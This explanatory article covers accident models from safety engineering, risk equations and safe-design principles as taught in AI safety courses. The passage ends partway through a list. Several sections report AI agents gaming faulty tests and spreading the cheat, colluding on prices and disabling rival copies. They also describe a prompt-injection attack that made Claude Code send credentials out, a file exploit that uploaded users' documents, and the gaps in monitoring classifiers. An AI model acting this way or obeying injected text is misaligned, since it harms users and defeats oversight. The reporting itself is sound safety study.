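# Accident models from safety engineering in AI safety textbooks and courses

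## What accident models are and how they entered AI safety teaching

An accident model is a theory of how and why accidents happen in a system. Engineers and social scientists built the best-known models over several decades by studying aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and spacecraft. Investigators use the models to explain past accidents, and designers use them to anticipate future ones. AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and since 2022 its courses and textbooks have taught the same models to machine learning students. The fullest treatment is chapter 4 of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

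The choice of accident model shapes what an investigator looks for and what an organisation then repairs. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, retell an accident at OpenAI during the training of GPT-2, an early language model. The developers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, the number that training pushes upward. The model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible, and the researchers, who were asleep, found out only when training had finished. An investigator who sees accidents as chains of events will trace this one to a single wrong character and correct it, which prevents that bug from recurring. Another who sees safety as a matter of control will ask why nothing could halt the run overnight, since an automatic halt would also catch future bugs.

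### Failure modes, hazards and threats

A failure mode is a way in which a system can fail, such as a leaking valve. For AI systems, Hendrycks gives the example of pursuing a wrong goal. A hazard is a source of potential harm. One hazard for AI is distribution shift, in which a system's surroundings change from the conditions it was trained in and its behaviour becomes hard to predict. A threat is a hazard with hostile intent behind it, as when someone plants corrupted examples in a training set to give the finished model hidden malicious functions.

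An earlier paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), also distinguishes inherent hazards from systemic ones. Inherent hazards belong to the system itself, like the dangerous materials in a chemical plant, while systemic hazards come from the people and institutions around it, such as a weak safety culture.

A hazard poses a risk only when people are exposed to it. A shark, for example, endangers nobody while people stay out of the water. Similarly, a test showing that a model could take over critical infrastructure establishes a hazard, but the size of the risk also depends on how likely the model is to try. Hendrycks therefore wants evaluators to assess propensities as well as capabilities.

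### The classic and extended risk equations

The classic equation multiplies the chance of an accident by the harm it would do:

Risk(hazard) = P(hazard) × severity(hazard)

A volcano that is likely to erupt far from people poses little risk, and so does a dormant one beside a city. To get the total risk of a system, an analyst multiplies each hazard's probability by its severity and adds the results.

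The extended version, which Hendrycks calls the disaster risk equation, brings in the people at risk:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h), summed over hazardous events h

A wet floor illustrates the four factors. Probability rises with the floor's slipperiness, severity with its hardness, exposure with the number of people who cross it, and vulnerability with the frailty of their bones. Because the factors multiply, reducing any one to zero removes the risk from that hazard. The equation is more a guide to thinking than a calculation. Hendrycks warns that it is not mathematically rigorous, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say the multiplication sign in their own version only indicates that the factors interact.

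Dividing risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability helps developers find places to intervene. In proxy gaming, for example, an AI system maximises a measurable stand-in for its designers' goal and neglects the goal itself. Developers can reduce exposure by watching for odd behaviour and flagging it early. They can reduce the hazard by limiting the system's power, so that a mistake does less damage. They can reduce vulnerability by choosing a more accurate measure or depending less on the system.

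A common extension divides by the ability to cope, meaning the capacity to recover afterwards:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

Here "hazard" covers both probability and severity. Good medical care improves the ability to cope by shortening the recovery of the person who slipped, so the risk falls. If the numerator stays at 1 while the ability to cope shrinks from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.001, the risk rises from 1 to 10 to 1,000, and it grows without limit as the ability to cope approaches zero. An existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, leaves no ability to recover, so Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that its risk is "limitlessly great".

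The infinity comes from the choice to put recovery in the denominator. Under the classic equation, the same catastrophe could have an enormous but finite severity. Infinite risks also can't be compared, and comparison was the purpose of the equation. A hazard with a one in ten chance of ruin and a hazard with a one in a billion chance both come out infinite, so a safety team cannot use the formula to decide which to work on first. The formula is still a sound warning that recoverable and unrecoverable losses do not belong on one scale. For setting a goal, Hendrycks goes back to plain probability. He argues that researchers should stop talking of "solving" alignment, the problem of matching an AI system's goals to human values, because no one can bring risk to zero. He suggests they aim to make catastrophic risks negligible, for instance by keeping the chance of existential catastrophe below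 0.01% per century.

### Nines of reliability

Percentages become awkward to compare when a system hardly ever fails, so engineers count nines. If p is the probability that a system works correctly on a given occasion, its nines of reliability are

k = −log10(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% has one nine, 99% has two and 99.9% has three. Each added nine divides the failure rate by ten, so the expected wait before a failure is ten times longer. Moving from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point but cuts failures by a factor of 100, while doubling reliability from 40% to 80% cuts them only by a factor of three.

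AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks through many successive actions, can fail often even when each step is reliable. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error spoils the task. Its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Reliability per step | Nines | 10 steps without error | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
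| 90% | 1 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 2 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A task ten times as long needs one more nine of per-step reliability, such as 99.9% instead of 99%, for roughly the same chance of success. Real agents depart from the assumptions, mostly in ways that improve their chances. Many can notice and repair a mistake. Errors also cluster, because some tasks are harder than others. If every step failed in one run out of a hundred and no step failed in the rest, the agent would still average 99% per step, but 99 of the 100 runs would succeed. The 37% figure therefore applies when errors are independent and fatal, and a per-step success rate alone does not predict how an agent will do on long tasks.

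Nines of reliability also don't measure the severity of failures. A game-playing program and a self-driving car may both have three nines, but the car's errors are far more dangerous. An analyst estimating risk still has to estimate the harm a failure would cause.

For unrecoverable losses, Hendrycks and Mazeika convert nines of reliability into expected survival time. They assume, for simplicity, that existential catastrophes strike at random at a constant average rate, so each additional nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. A risk of 0.01% per century is four nines per century, with an expected wait of 10,000 centuries, or a million years. Most industries have a level of reliability beyond which the remaining risk is acceptable. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risks have no such level, since humanity cannot tolerate even one such failure, and they want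 developers to keep adding nines. The textbook refers to a negligible level of risk, which is a milder standard and easier for a regulator or a company to act on.

### The forerunners, 2018 to 2021

The first work to apply accident research to AI drew mainly on the study of organisations. It started from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow, a sociologist writing after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued that some systems are so complex and tightly coupled that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable. Other researchers responded by studying high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and power grids, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents.

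Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, observed that every AI system is deployed by a human organisation, and argued that in high-risk uses the people and software together must meet the standard of a high-reliability organisation. If the surrounding organisation cannot meet that standard, the system should not be deployed. In the same year Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, applied Perrow's theory to the regulation of AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, draws on Perrow to explain how hazardous systems fail and, citing Dietterich, on high-reliability organisations to explain how they succeed.

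Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, went furthest towards a working method. They combined both bodies of theory into a framework for examining an AI system before it fails, and looked at the properties of the system near an accident instead of searching for a root cause. They also reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. The sample is small and includes only what people chose to report, but it suggests that unintentional hazards, the usual subject of safety engineering, accounted for most of the recorded incidents in those years.

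### The 2022 paper and course

In June 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika shifted the emphasis from organisations to engineering tools. Their paper supplied definitions, the risk equation that includes the ability to cope, and the nines of reliability, and linked them to machine learning research. Robustness research, which helps a model withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability. Monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces the hazards that come from the model itself. A fourth area, systemic safety, addresses the model's surroundings and affects every term in the equation. This gave students a way to organise research topics using a general formula. The pairings are not always exact, since a monitor that stops a model before it acts lowers the probability of an accident as much as it lowers anyone's exposure to it.

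Older methods look for a root cause that sets off a sequence of events. Hendrycks and Mazeika also objected in the paper to this approach, because modern systems are full of feedback loops and diffuse influences, such as safety culture and competitive pressure. They concluded that it would be a mistake to demand that every safety project show a direct link to a particular failure. This view protects useful work on culture or monitoring tools, but it also makes it hard to prove a project useless when its supposed benefits are all indirect.

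Hendrycks had meanwhile spent eight months preparing a university-style course, Introduction to ML Safety. TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022), using their forum names, presented it on 6 August 2022 in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, while students in a summer programme were trying it out. They wanted to reach machine learning researchers who did not already accept that AI might pose an existential risk. The first unit after the background material covered hazard analysis, with one lecture each on risk decomposition, accident models and black swans, which are unforeseen extreme events.

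The middle lecture gave students four models or methods in one sitting:

- failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and ease of detection
- the bow tie, which sorts safeguards into those before and those after an accident
- the Swiss cheese model, which pictures safeguards as layers with holes in them
- STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a property of the whole system

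Of these accident models, only STAMP rejects a simple line of causes, so it comes closest to the view of accidents that Hendrycks and Mazeika were defending. Yet the course schedule lists it only in that lecture, while robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety each had their own unit. Students learned that the systems view was better but then spent most of their time on the properties of single AI models. The course ran again in spring 2023 as an eight-week online programme of about five hours a week, advertised in *Skill up in ML for AI safety*.

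### The 2023 survey and the 2024 textbook

In June 2023 Hendrycks and his colleagues published a survey of catastrophic AI risks that returned to high-reliability organisations. One of its main chapters, on accidents at AI companies, opens with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The chapter adopts Perrow's view that accidents in complex systems are normal, and advises companies to concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes. It presents high-reliability organisations as the hopeful example, but cautions that their practices are not a complete solution. Its recommendations include appointing a chief risk officer and assigning at least 30% of a company's research scientists to safety.

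The 2024 textbook chapter combined the two strands. It starts with the risk equations and nines and moves on to principles of safe design, the Swiss cheese model, the bow tie and fault trees, which replace the FMEA taught in the lectures. Hendrycks then calls these methods too simple for complex systems and turns to systemic models and rare, extreme events. On the chapter's web page, *Safety Engineering*, he recommends books by Perrow, by Nancy Leveson, the engineer who devised STAMP, and by Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan". The list also includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI company's own safety rules.

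Hendrycks begins the chapter by explaining why AI safety should borrow from safety engineering. Each technology has its own applications and risks, so safety measures copied from another dangerous technology, such as airplanes or nuclear weapons, may mislead, and they leave gaps where AI has no counterpart in that technology. Safety engineers study all kinds of systems and have identified principles that apply flexibly to new ones. On this view, AI safety is a special case of safety engineering, concerned with avoiding AI-related catastrophes. The developers had already made much the same case in the 2022 course announcement. They added that some fields that use these concepts, such as information security and defence, must deal with powerful adversaries, as AI safety must.

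The argument is more convincing for some of the borrowed ideas than for others. The vocabulary transfers easily, because anyone can ask who is exposed to a new AI system and how they would recover from its failure, whether or not the system resembles a reactor. Perrow's thesis and the research on high-reliability organisations are claims about how particular industries behave, so they need fresh evidence before anyone relies on them at a company that trains language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that the concepts have proved useful across dozens of industries, which supports their breadth. But according to the 2023 survey, reactors rest on well-understood theory and highly tested components, and deep learning has neither. A general framework drawn from such industries may carry over some of their assumptions.

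### Courses in 2025

The textbook has its own online course, and the *Featured Projects* page on its website lists student work from cohorts in spring and summer 2025. Other teachers have used the material selectively. The chapter by Grey and Segerie in the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, treats accidents as an amplifier of other risks. Its short section on accidents uses the examples of Challenger and the Mariner 1 space probe, which was lost because of a missing hyphen in its guidance code. The section presents defence in depth and staged deployment as standard practice but names no accident model, so readers learn that small errors can be disastrous but get little help in analysing how.

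At Carnegie Mellon University, by contrast, students learn a lot about method and little about catastrophe. In *Planning for Mistakes*, an autumn 2025 lecture for the course Machine Learning in Production, Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) tell students to treat a machine learning model as an unreliable component that will eventually make mistakes, and to make the rest of the system safe regardless. Their main example is a driverless train that must not trap passengers in its doors. Students list everyone with a stake in the train, the losses each could suffer and the requirements that would prevent those losses, then draw a fault tree to find out how a requirement might fail. The listing exercise comes from STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, but Kaestner and Vasilescu teach only the opening steps of STPA and present them as structured brainstorming.

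## Safe-design principles applied to AI systems and the companies that build them

Safety engineers in many industries rely on the same design principles, and Hendrycks's textbook adapts eight of them to AI: redundancy, separation of duties, least privilege, fail-safes, antifragility, negative feedback, transparency, and defence in depth (layering several safeguards). He wants developers to build these in from the start and to apply them to the model's surroundings too, including its security and the company that trains it. Each principle depends on a condition that holds in its original setting but that AI developers often have to create themselves.

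### Redundancy

Redundancy means having several components that can do the same critical job, so that one failure does not cause an accident. If a car's foot brake fails, the driver can still slow down with the handbrake. For AI, Hendrycks suggests a moral parliament, in which an agent facing a moral decision would simulate delegates for several ethical theories or affected groups, let them negotiate and vote, and follow the result. If one theory recommended something terrible in an unusual case, the other delegates could outvote its delegate.

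Backups help only if they do not all fail together. A foot brake and a handbrake usually work through different mechanisms, so a fluid leak that disables the foot brake leaves the handbrake working. A moral parliament protects against a flaw in one ethical theory, but its delegates would probably all run on one model. If that model misunderstood the situation, every delegate would start from the same mistake.

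Running several copies of a model has the same weakness. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes individual agents as "low variance", meaning they often act alike where people would differ. In one experiment, 30 agents on the same model began building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. In another, researchers asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. Over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects hit similar failures. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different backgrounds and run on different models. Still, a developer who asks five copies of a model to check a risky decision may get the same opinion from all of them.

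Engineers try to avoid shared failures through diversity. They develop a second component independently of the first and compare the results. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who specialise in software for critical systems such as aircraft, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that this surely makes a system more reliable, but that the two components can't be assumed to fail independently and the benefit is very hard to measure. Their warning applies strongly to language models, because rival companies train on much of the same text. A model from another company is probably a better backup than a second copy of the same model, but it may still make some of the same errors.

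### Separation of duties

Separation of duties prevents any one person from misusing a whole system. Hendrycks gives the example of a laboratory that keeps two chemicals in separate cupboards, with a different person in charge of each, because they explode when mixed in quantity. His AI version divides complex work among many models, each specialised for one task, instead of giving it all to one general model.

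Developers have largely built general models instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits a single underlying model with large software migrations, working electronic devices and solutions to two open problems in black hole physics. Companies can still divide work among agents, but the agents may all be copies of one general model. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one such team, with a leader and 999 helpers, that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

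Dividing work among several parties makes a system safer only if they do not collude. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

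Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without any agreement. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code to suit the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

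In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' code. In most of them, an automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. The main results come from several experiments with different set-ups, so the rows are only roughly comparable:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
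| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| Unlabelled work in a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| Unlabelled work in the same networks, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

Some agents also cheated without an example. Of 68 single agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents who had an empty file and were not told this, 4 cheated.

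The reviewer experiment is the closest test of separated duties. The reviewer ran on the same model as the workers, yet it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. A copy of the workers' model can therefore be a strict reviewer, at least when the cheat is plain in the code. But the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw it went on to cheat. A review has to control what other agents see as well as what the system accepts. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. It is still unknown whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop the spread.

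Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

The experiments provide limited evidence about copies of one model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The first 14 experiments all used a single OpenAI model. Other OpenAI models and two open models were also susceptible, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The study shows that agents can stop being independent once they read each other's work, but it doesn't compare teams of copies with mixed teams, so it can't show that sharing a model made the spread worse. Mixing models might not solve the problem, since models from several developers were susceptible.

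Companies now separate some of the checking from the work. Martin reports that in the Fermat project, a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs into categories) examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions offline. Companies can also separate duties between people. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and announced plans for an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An outside reviewer has no stake in defending how the tests were run, but it still depends on the company for evidence.

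### Loose coupling

The 2022 paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika also listed loose coupling, which means leaving enough slack between components that a failure in one does not quickly spread to the rest and operators have more time to adjust. The textbook's list omits loose coupling and adds antifragility and negative feedback.

Agents working in teams can disrupt each other through any resource they share. In one Anthropic experiment, agents managing jobs on a system with limited capacity wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Martin and colleagues met a similar problem when they put 100 agents on one machine. They had to stop or restart more than half of those runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, so they gave each agent its own virtual machine. Anthropic has also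 separated the parts of a single agent, so that engineers can replace its activity log, control program or workspace without disturbing the other two.

But agents that work together can't be completely isolated. The 1,000 agents in the Fermat project still needed a shared database to divide up tasks and exchange notes. That database could spread a bad idea much as the file did in Vaid's experiments. Developers can give each agent its own machine fairly easily, but must decide more carefully what the agents may read from one another.

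### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege limits each person or program to the access its task requires. In the laboratory example, this means locking each chemical in a cupboard that only the person in charge of that chemical can open. Hendrycks suggests that developers avoid connecting AI systems to the internet or giving them administrator access to confidential information.

Anthropic restricts users' access by offering one model under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. For agents, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends setting hard limits on what an agent can access before trying to steer its behaviour. Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, can access only the folders its user selects. It can be allowed to read files, to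 change them, or to change but not delete them. It cannot access the user's passwords, and it works with a limited token that administrators can revoke.

Asking users to approve each action was less reliable. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as requests accumulated. The model's own safeguards may also fail when a trusted user has been deceived. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that contained a hidden request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Its safeguards detected nothing unusual because the instructions came from a legitimate user. Blocking access to the credentials or to the outside address would have prevented the theft.

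For least privilege to work, designers have to know everything that a permission allows. Anthropic's Cowork could contact only approved internet addresses, including one of Anthropic's own. An outsider reported that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account at that address. The filter checked where the data was going, but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own token.

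The principle also sets no upper limit on an agent's power, because the minimum access an agent needs grows with the task. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. A company that wants an upper limit must decide which tasks it will not delegate.

### Guards around an untrusted component

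Even a tightly limited agent can misuse the access it has. When engineers cannot show that a component is reliable, they often put a simpler, thoroughly tested guard around it to check its behaviour as it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a guard can work without a detailed model of the component. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, can monitor a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and act if they leave their known safe range.

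Guards are most useful where checking a result is easier than producing it, as with mathematical proof. The agents in the Fermat project wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so readers can trust the proof without trusting the agents. They still need to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about. Engineers face the same problem with requirements, because a guard can correctly enforce the wrong limit. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to flawed safety requirements, and none to a failure to verify that the system met them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

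For most of what AI agents do, such as writing emails or changing software, no complete checker exists. Developers often use classifiers as guards, but these are also machine learning models and make mistakes. Anthropic reports that the classifier approving commands in Claude Code blocks about 0.4% of harmless ones and misses about 17% of overeager actions. It is useful, but far less reliable than the guards on a reactor. Restrictions on files and network traffic come closer to that reliability because they apply whatever the model does.

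Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or diverse backups in the company and government safety frameworks they examined in 2024. Those frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Anthropic's containment work addresses some of this criticism, but only for one company. It also confirms that guards need testing, because the widely used isolation tools held up well while the faults appeared in software Anthropic had written around them, including the address filter in Cowork.

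### Fail-safes

A fail-safe keeps a malfunctioning system from doing harm. In a lift, for example, tension in the cables holds the brakes open, so if the cables break, the brakes clamp onto the rails. Hendrycks proposes several fail-safes for AI. One component could track an agent's confidence in its decisions and stop the agent when confidence falls too low, while another could estimate the probability of harm. A kill switch could shut off every instance of a system.

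Lift brakes work well partly because the failure itself triggers them. A confidence monitor lacks this advantage, since an agent that is wrong but confident will carry on. An external guard is safer here because it does not rely on the agent's own confidence estimate. A kill switch depends on someone noticing the problem in time.

The brakes also work because a stationary lift is nearly always safer than a falling one, but stopping an AI agent can be dangerous. If an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new database and has deleted some old files before copying them, an immediate stop would leave the records incomplete. If many hospitals depended on the same model, shutting off every instance could interrupt care at all of them at once.

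To plan for such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish four conditions: a system may be working normally, be in an error state, have failed in a way that keeps losses to a minimum, or have caused a serious loss. Designers plan how the system will recover from the last three as well as how to prevent them. In the hospital example, the agent could keep every old file until someone had checked the new one, and staff could have a simpler system to fall back on. The Fermat project had some of this protection. Each agent worked on its own branch, and a grader checked what it submitted to the shared proof. Stopping one agent would therefore have lost its unfinished work without damaging the rest.

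### Negative feedback

Negative feedback counteracts a change before it grows too large. For example, when a person's temperature rises, sweating brings it down. Hendrycks proposes AI watchdogs that detect when a system is becoming too powerful or behaving dangerously. They could trigger a response, such as disconnecting the system from the internet, restoring an earlier version, or deploying other AIs trained to disempower it.

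A safeguard milder than a complete stop is already in use. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, separate classifiers look for possible misuse in requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Users still get a response, which avoids some of the harm of stopping completely. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they sometimes flag harmless requests. The older model also keeps answering until the user starts a new chat, even if their later requests are harmless.

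For feedback to work, the system has to measure the right thing and respond faster than the danger grows. Temperature is easy to measure, but no single number measures an AI system's power. Using AIs to disempower other AIs also risks escalation. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Each countermeasure provoked a stronger one, which is positive feedback. The result depended heavily on the model, and with Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Nobody had trained these agents to police other AIs, but developers who train agents to do so should test how the targeted AIs respond.

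### Antifragility and continued learning

Antifragile things become stronger under stress. Bones grow denser when they carry weight, and a team can improve by studying its failures. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could become antifragile by continuing to learn after release, so that after making a bad decision in one situation, they would avoid it in the next.

He also gives the best-known warning against doing so. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. It soon began posting racist and sexist remarks, some apparently its own inventions, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. Exercise strengthens bones because the body responds usefully to strain, but Tay learned from whatever its users told it, and nobody checked those lessons before they affected its behaviour. Continued learning therefore needs a reliable way to separate good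 lessons from bad ones.

A similar problem can arise without any change to the underlying model. In Vaid's experiments, where the models did not learn permanently, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so a new start removed most of the effect. Agents that keep a memory between sessions benefit less from a new start. Anthropic warns that a malicious instruction saved in an agent's memory will load again every time the agent starts.

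Learning is safer when the organisation does it rather than the AI system. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that Claude Code could run an attacker's code before asking whether the user trusted a folder. Engineers changed the program to wait for the user's answer, and the company advised other developers to treat local project files with the same suspicion as requests from the internet. People decided what the failures meant before they changed the product. This is slower than the way Tay learned, but it lets a company reject a bad lesson.

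### Transparency

Transparency means that operators know enough about a system to use it safely. Pilots need to know what an autopilot does, how to switch it on and how to override it. For AI, Hendrycks points to interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, which could help people anticipate poor or deceptive decisions.

The AI version requires a different kind of knowledge. A pilot can fly safely without reading the autopilot's code because engineers have established how it behaves. Nobody has done this for large AI models, so researchers study their internal activity. Vaid did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using a probe that detects a pattern in that activity. The probe's scale ran from 0, for an agent working alone, to 1, for an agent told that it could cheat. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, while those that saw the same cheat without a label scored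 0.35. This fits the idea that the model treated acceptance as permission. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and an operator would need much more than this kind of reading to know when to intervene.

Transparency also depends on the operator's skill. Anthropic could reasonably ask programmers to approve Claude Code's commands because most of them can read the commands. It gave Cowork stricter isolation because office workers usually cannot read such commands. That isolation hid Claude's activity from companies' security software. Administrators can retrieve logs only afterwards, so they may not learn of a problem until the agent has acted.

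## The Swiss cheese model and layered defences

Defence in depth, the last of Hendrycks's eight principles, means placing several safeguards between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that one can stop an accident when another fails. Nuclear engineers have long used this approach, and *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) describes three barriers at a reactor. Cladding around the fuel contains the radiation, a shutdown system stops the reaction if the cladding fails, and a containment building surrounds the reactor in case both fail.

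The Swiss cheese model turns the idea of layered defences into a picture of how accidents happen. It is the first accident model in Hendrycks's chapter, and it also appears in the main international reports on AI safety. The picture does not show how often the layers fail together, which heavily affects how much protection they give.

### Reason's model

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) recounts that James Reason, the British psychologist behind the model, became interested in error in the early 1970s, after he put cat food in the teapot while making tea as his cat howled to be fed. He began collecting such slips. During the 1980s, accident reports increasingly discussed organisations, and Reason wanted to show how managers' decisions contribute to disasters. One evening in 1987, he and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched a model on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall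 drew overlapping planes, an idea from nuclear defence in depth, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air safety bureau, later suggested the Swiss cheese image.

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) presented the best-known version of the model to doctors. The slices are layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, skilled staff and procedures. A hole in one layer rarely causes harm, because there are other layers behind it. An accident usually happens only when holes in many layers briefly line up. The holes also open, close and move, so a system's exposure to accidents can change within a day.

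Reason traces the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are errors and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, such as a nurse who gives the wrong dose. Their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers, and may go unnoticed for years. They can make errors more likely, for example through understaffing, or create lasting weaknesses, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even if people swat them one by one, and latent conditions to the swamps where the mosquitoes breed. In the GPT-2 accident, the flipped sign was an active failure and the lack of an automatic halt was a latent condition.

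A single latent condition can also weaken several layers at once. Cuts to the maintenance budget, for example, may lead to unreliable alarms, untested valves and tired staff. After studying accidents such as Challenger, Reason drew a 1993 version of the model with a direct path from management decisions to the defences. Operators can also weaken several layers. At Chernobyl, they switched off one safety system after another. At Bhopal, the Indian pesticide plant where a gas leak killed thousands in 1984, several safeguards were out of action on the same night.

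### How AI safety adapted the picture

In Hendrycks's version, the slices are safeguards such as safety culture, red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and anomaly detection. Developers can improve safety by adding slices or shrinking holes. His account of the model leaves out active failures, latent conditions and the movement of the holes, although he discusses underlying causes elsewhere in the chapter.

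The AI version changes the role of management. In Reason's first version, the planes included senior decision-makers and line managers, whose choices affected everything further along. The AI version makes safety culture one slice among many, which hides its effect on the other slices. A company with a poor safety culture will probably also rush its red teaming and neglect its monitors.

The static picture also doesn't show how the holes change. Claude Code users paid less attention to permission requests as the requests accumulated, so that hole grew with use. An update to a model may close one weakness and open another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in the text of *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update published that November, and call for continual testing as models and attacks change. But their diagram shows four fixed layers: safer training, safeguards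 in the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm. According to the caption, current techniques are all flawed, but layering them can give much stronger protection.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that "multiple independent and overlapping layers" may be advisable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also emphasised independence, defining defence in depth as layers of independent safeguards. One of its examples combines a model trained to be safe with input filters, output filters and a content monitor. The report doesn't show that these four safeguards would fail independently, and it notes that evidence of how well safeguards work in practice is limited.

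Both reports, like Hendrycks, compare AI safeguards to measures against infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together substantially reduce the risk of infection. The comparison is helpful partly because these measures work by different physical means. A filter and a monitor that are both language models have much more in common. Even the disease measures can fail together, since a person who distrusts health advice may skip all three.

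Developers have adopted the approach too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind uses it in its plans against misuse. The 2026 report adds that several companies' safety frameworks refer to it, but that such frameworks rarely set numerical limits on risk. A company can therefore claim layered protection without estimating how much the layers protect.

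### Three layers at 90%

Hendrycks does attach a number. He suggests that a new layer often removes about 90% of the risk still present, which adds one nine of reliability. Three such layers leave

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of the original risk. He gives three examples:

- Adversarial fine-tuning, extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, stops 90% of the harmful requests it receives.
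- An artificial conscience makes the model less likely to harm people in pursuit of its objective, but fails 10% of the time.
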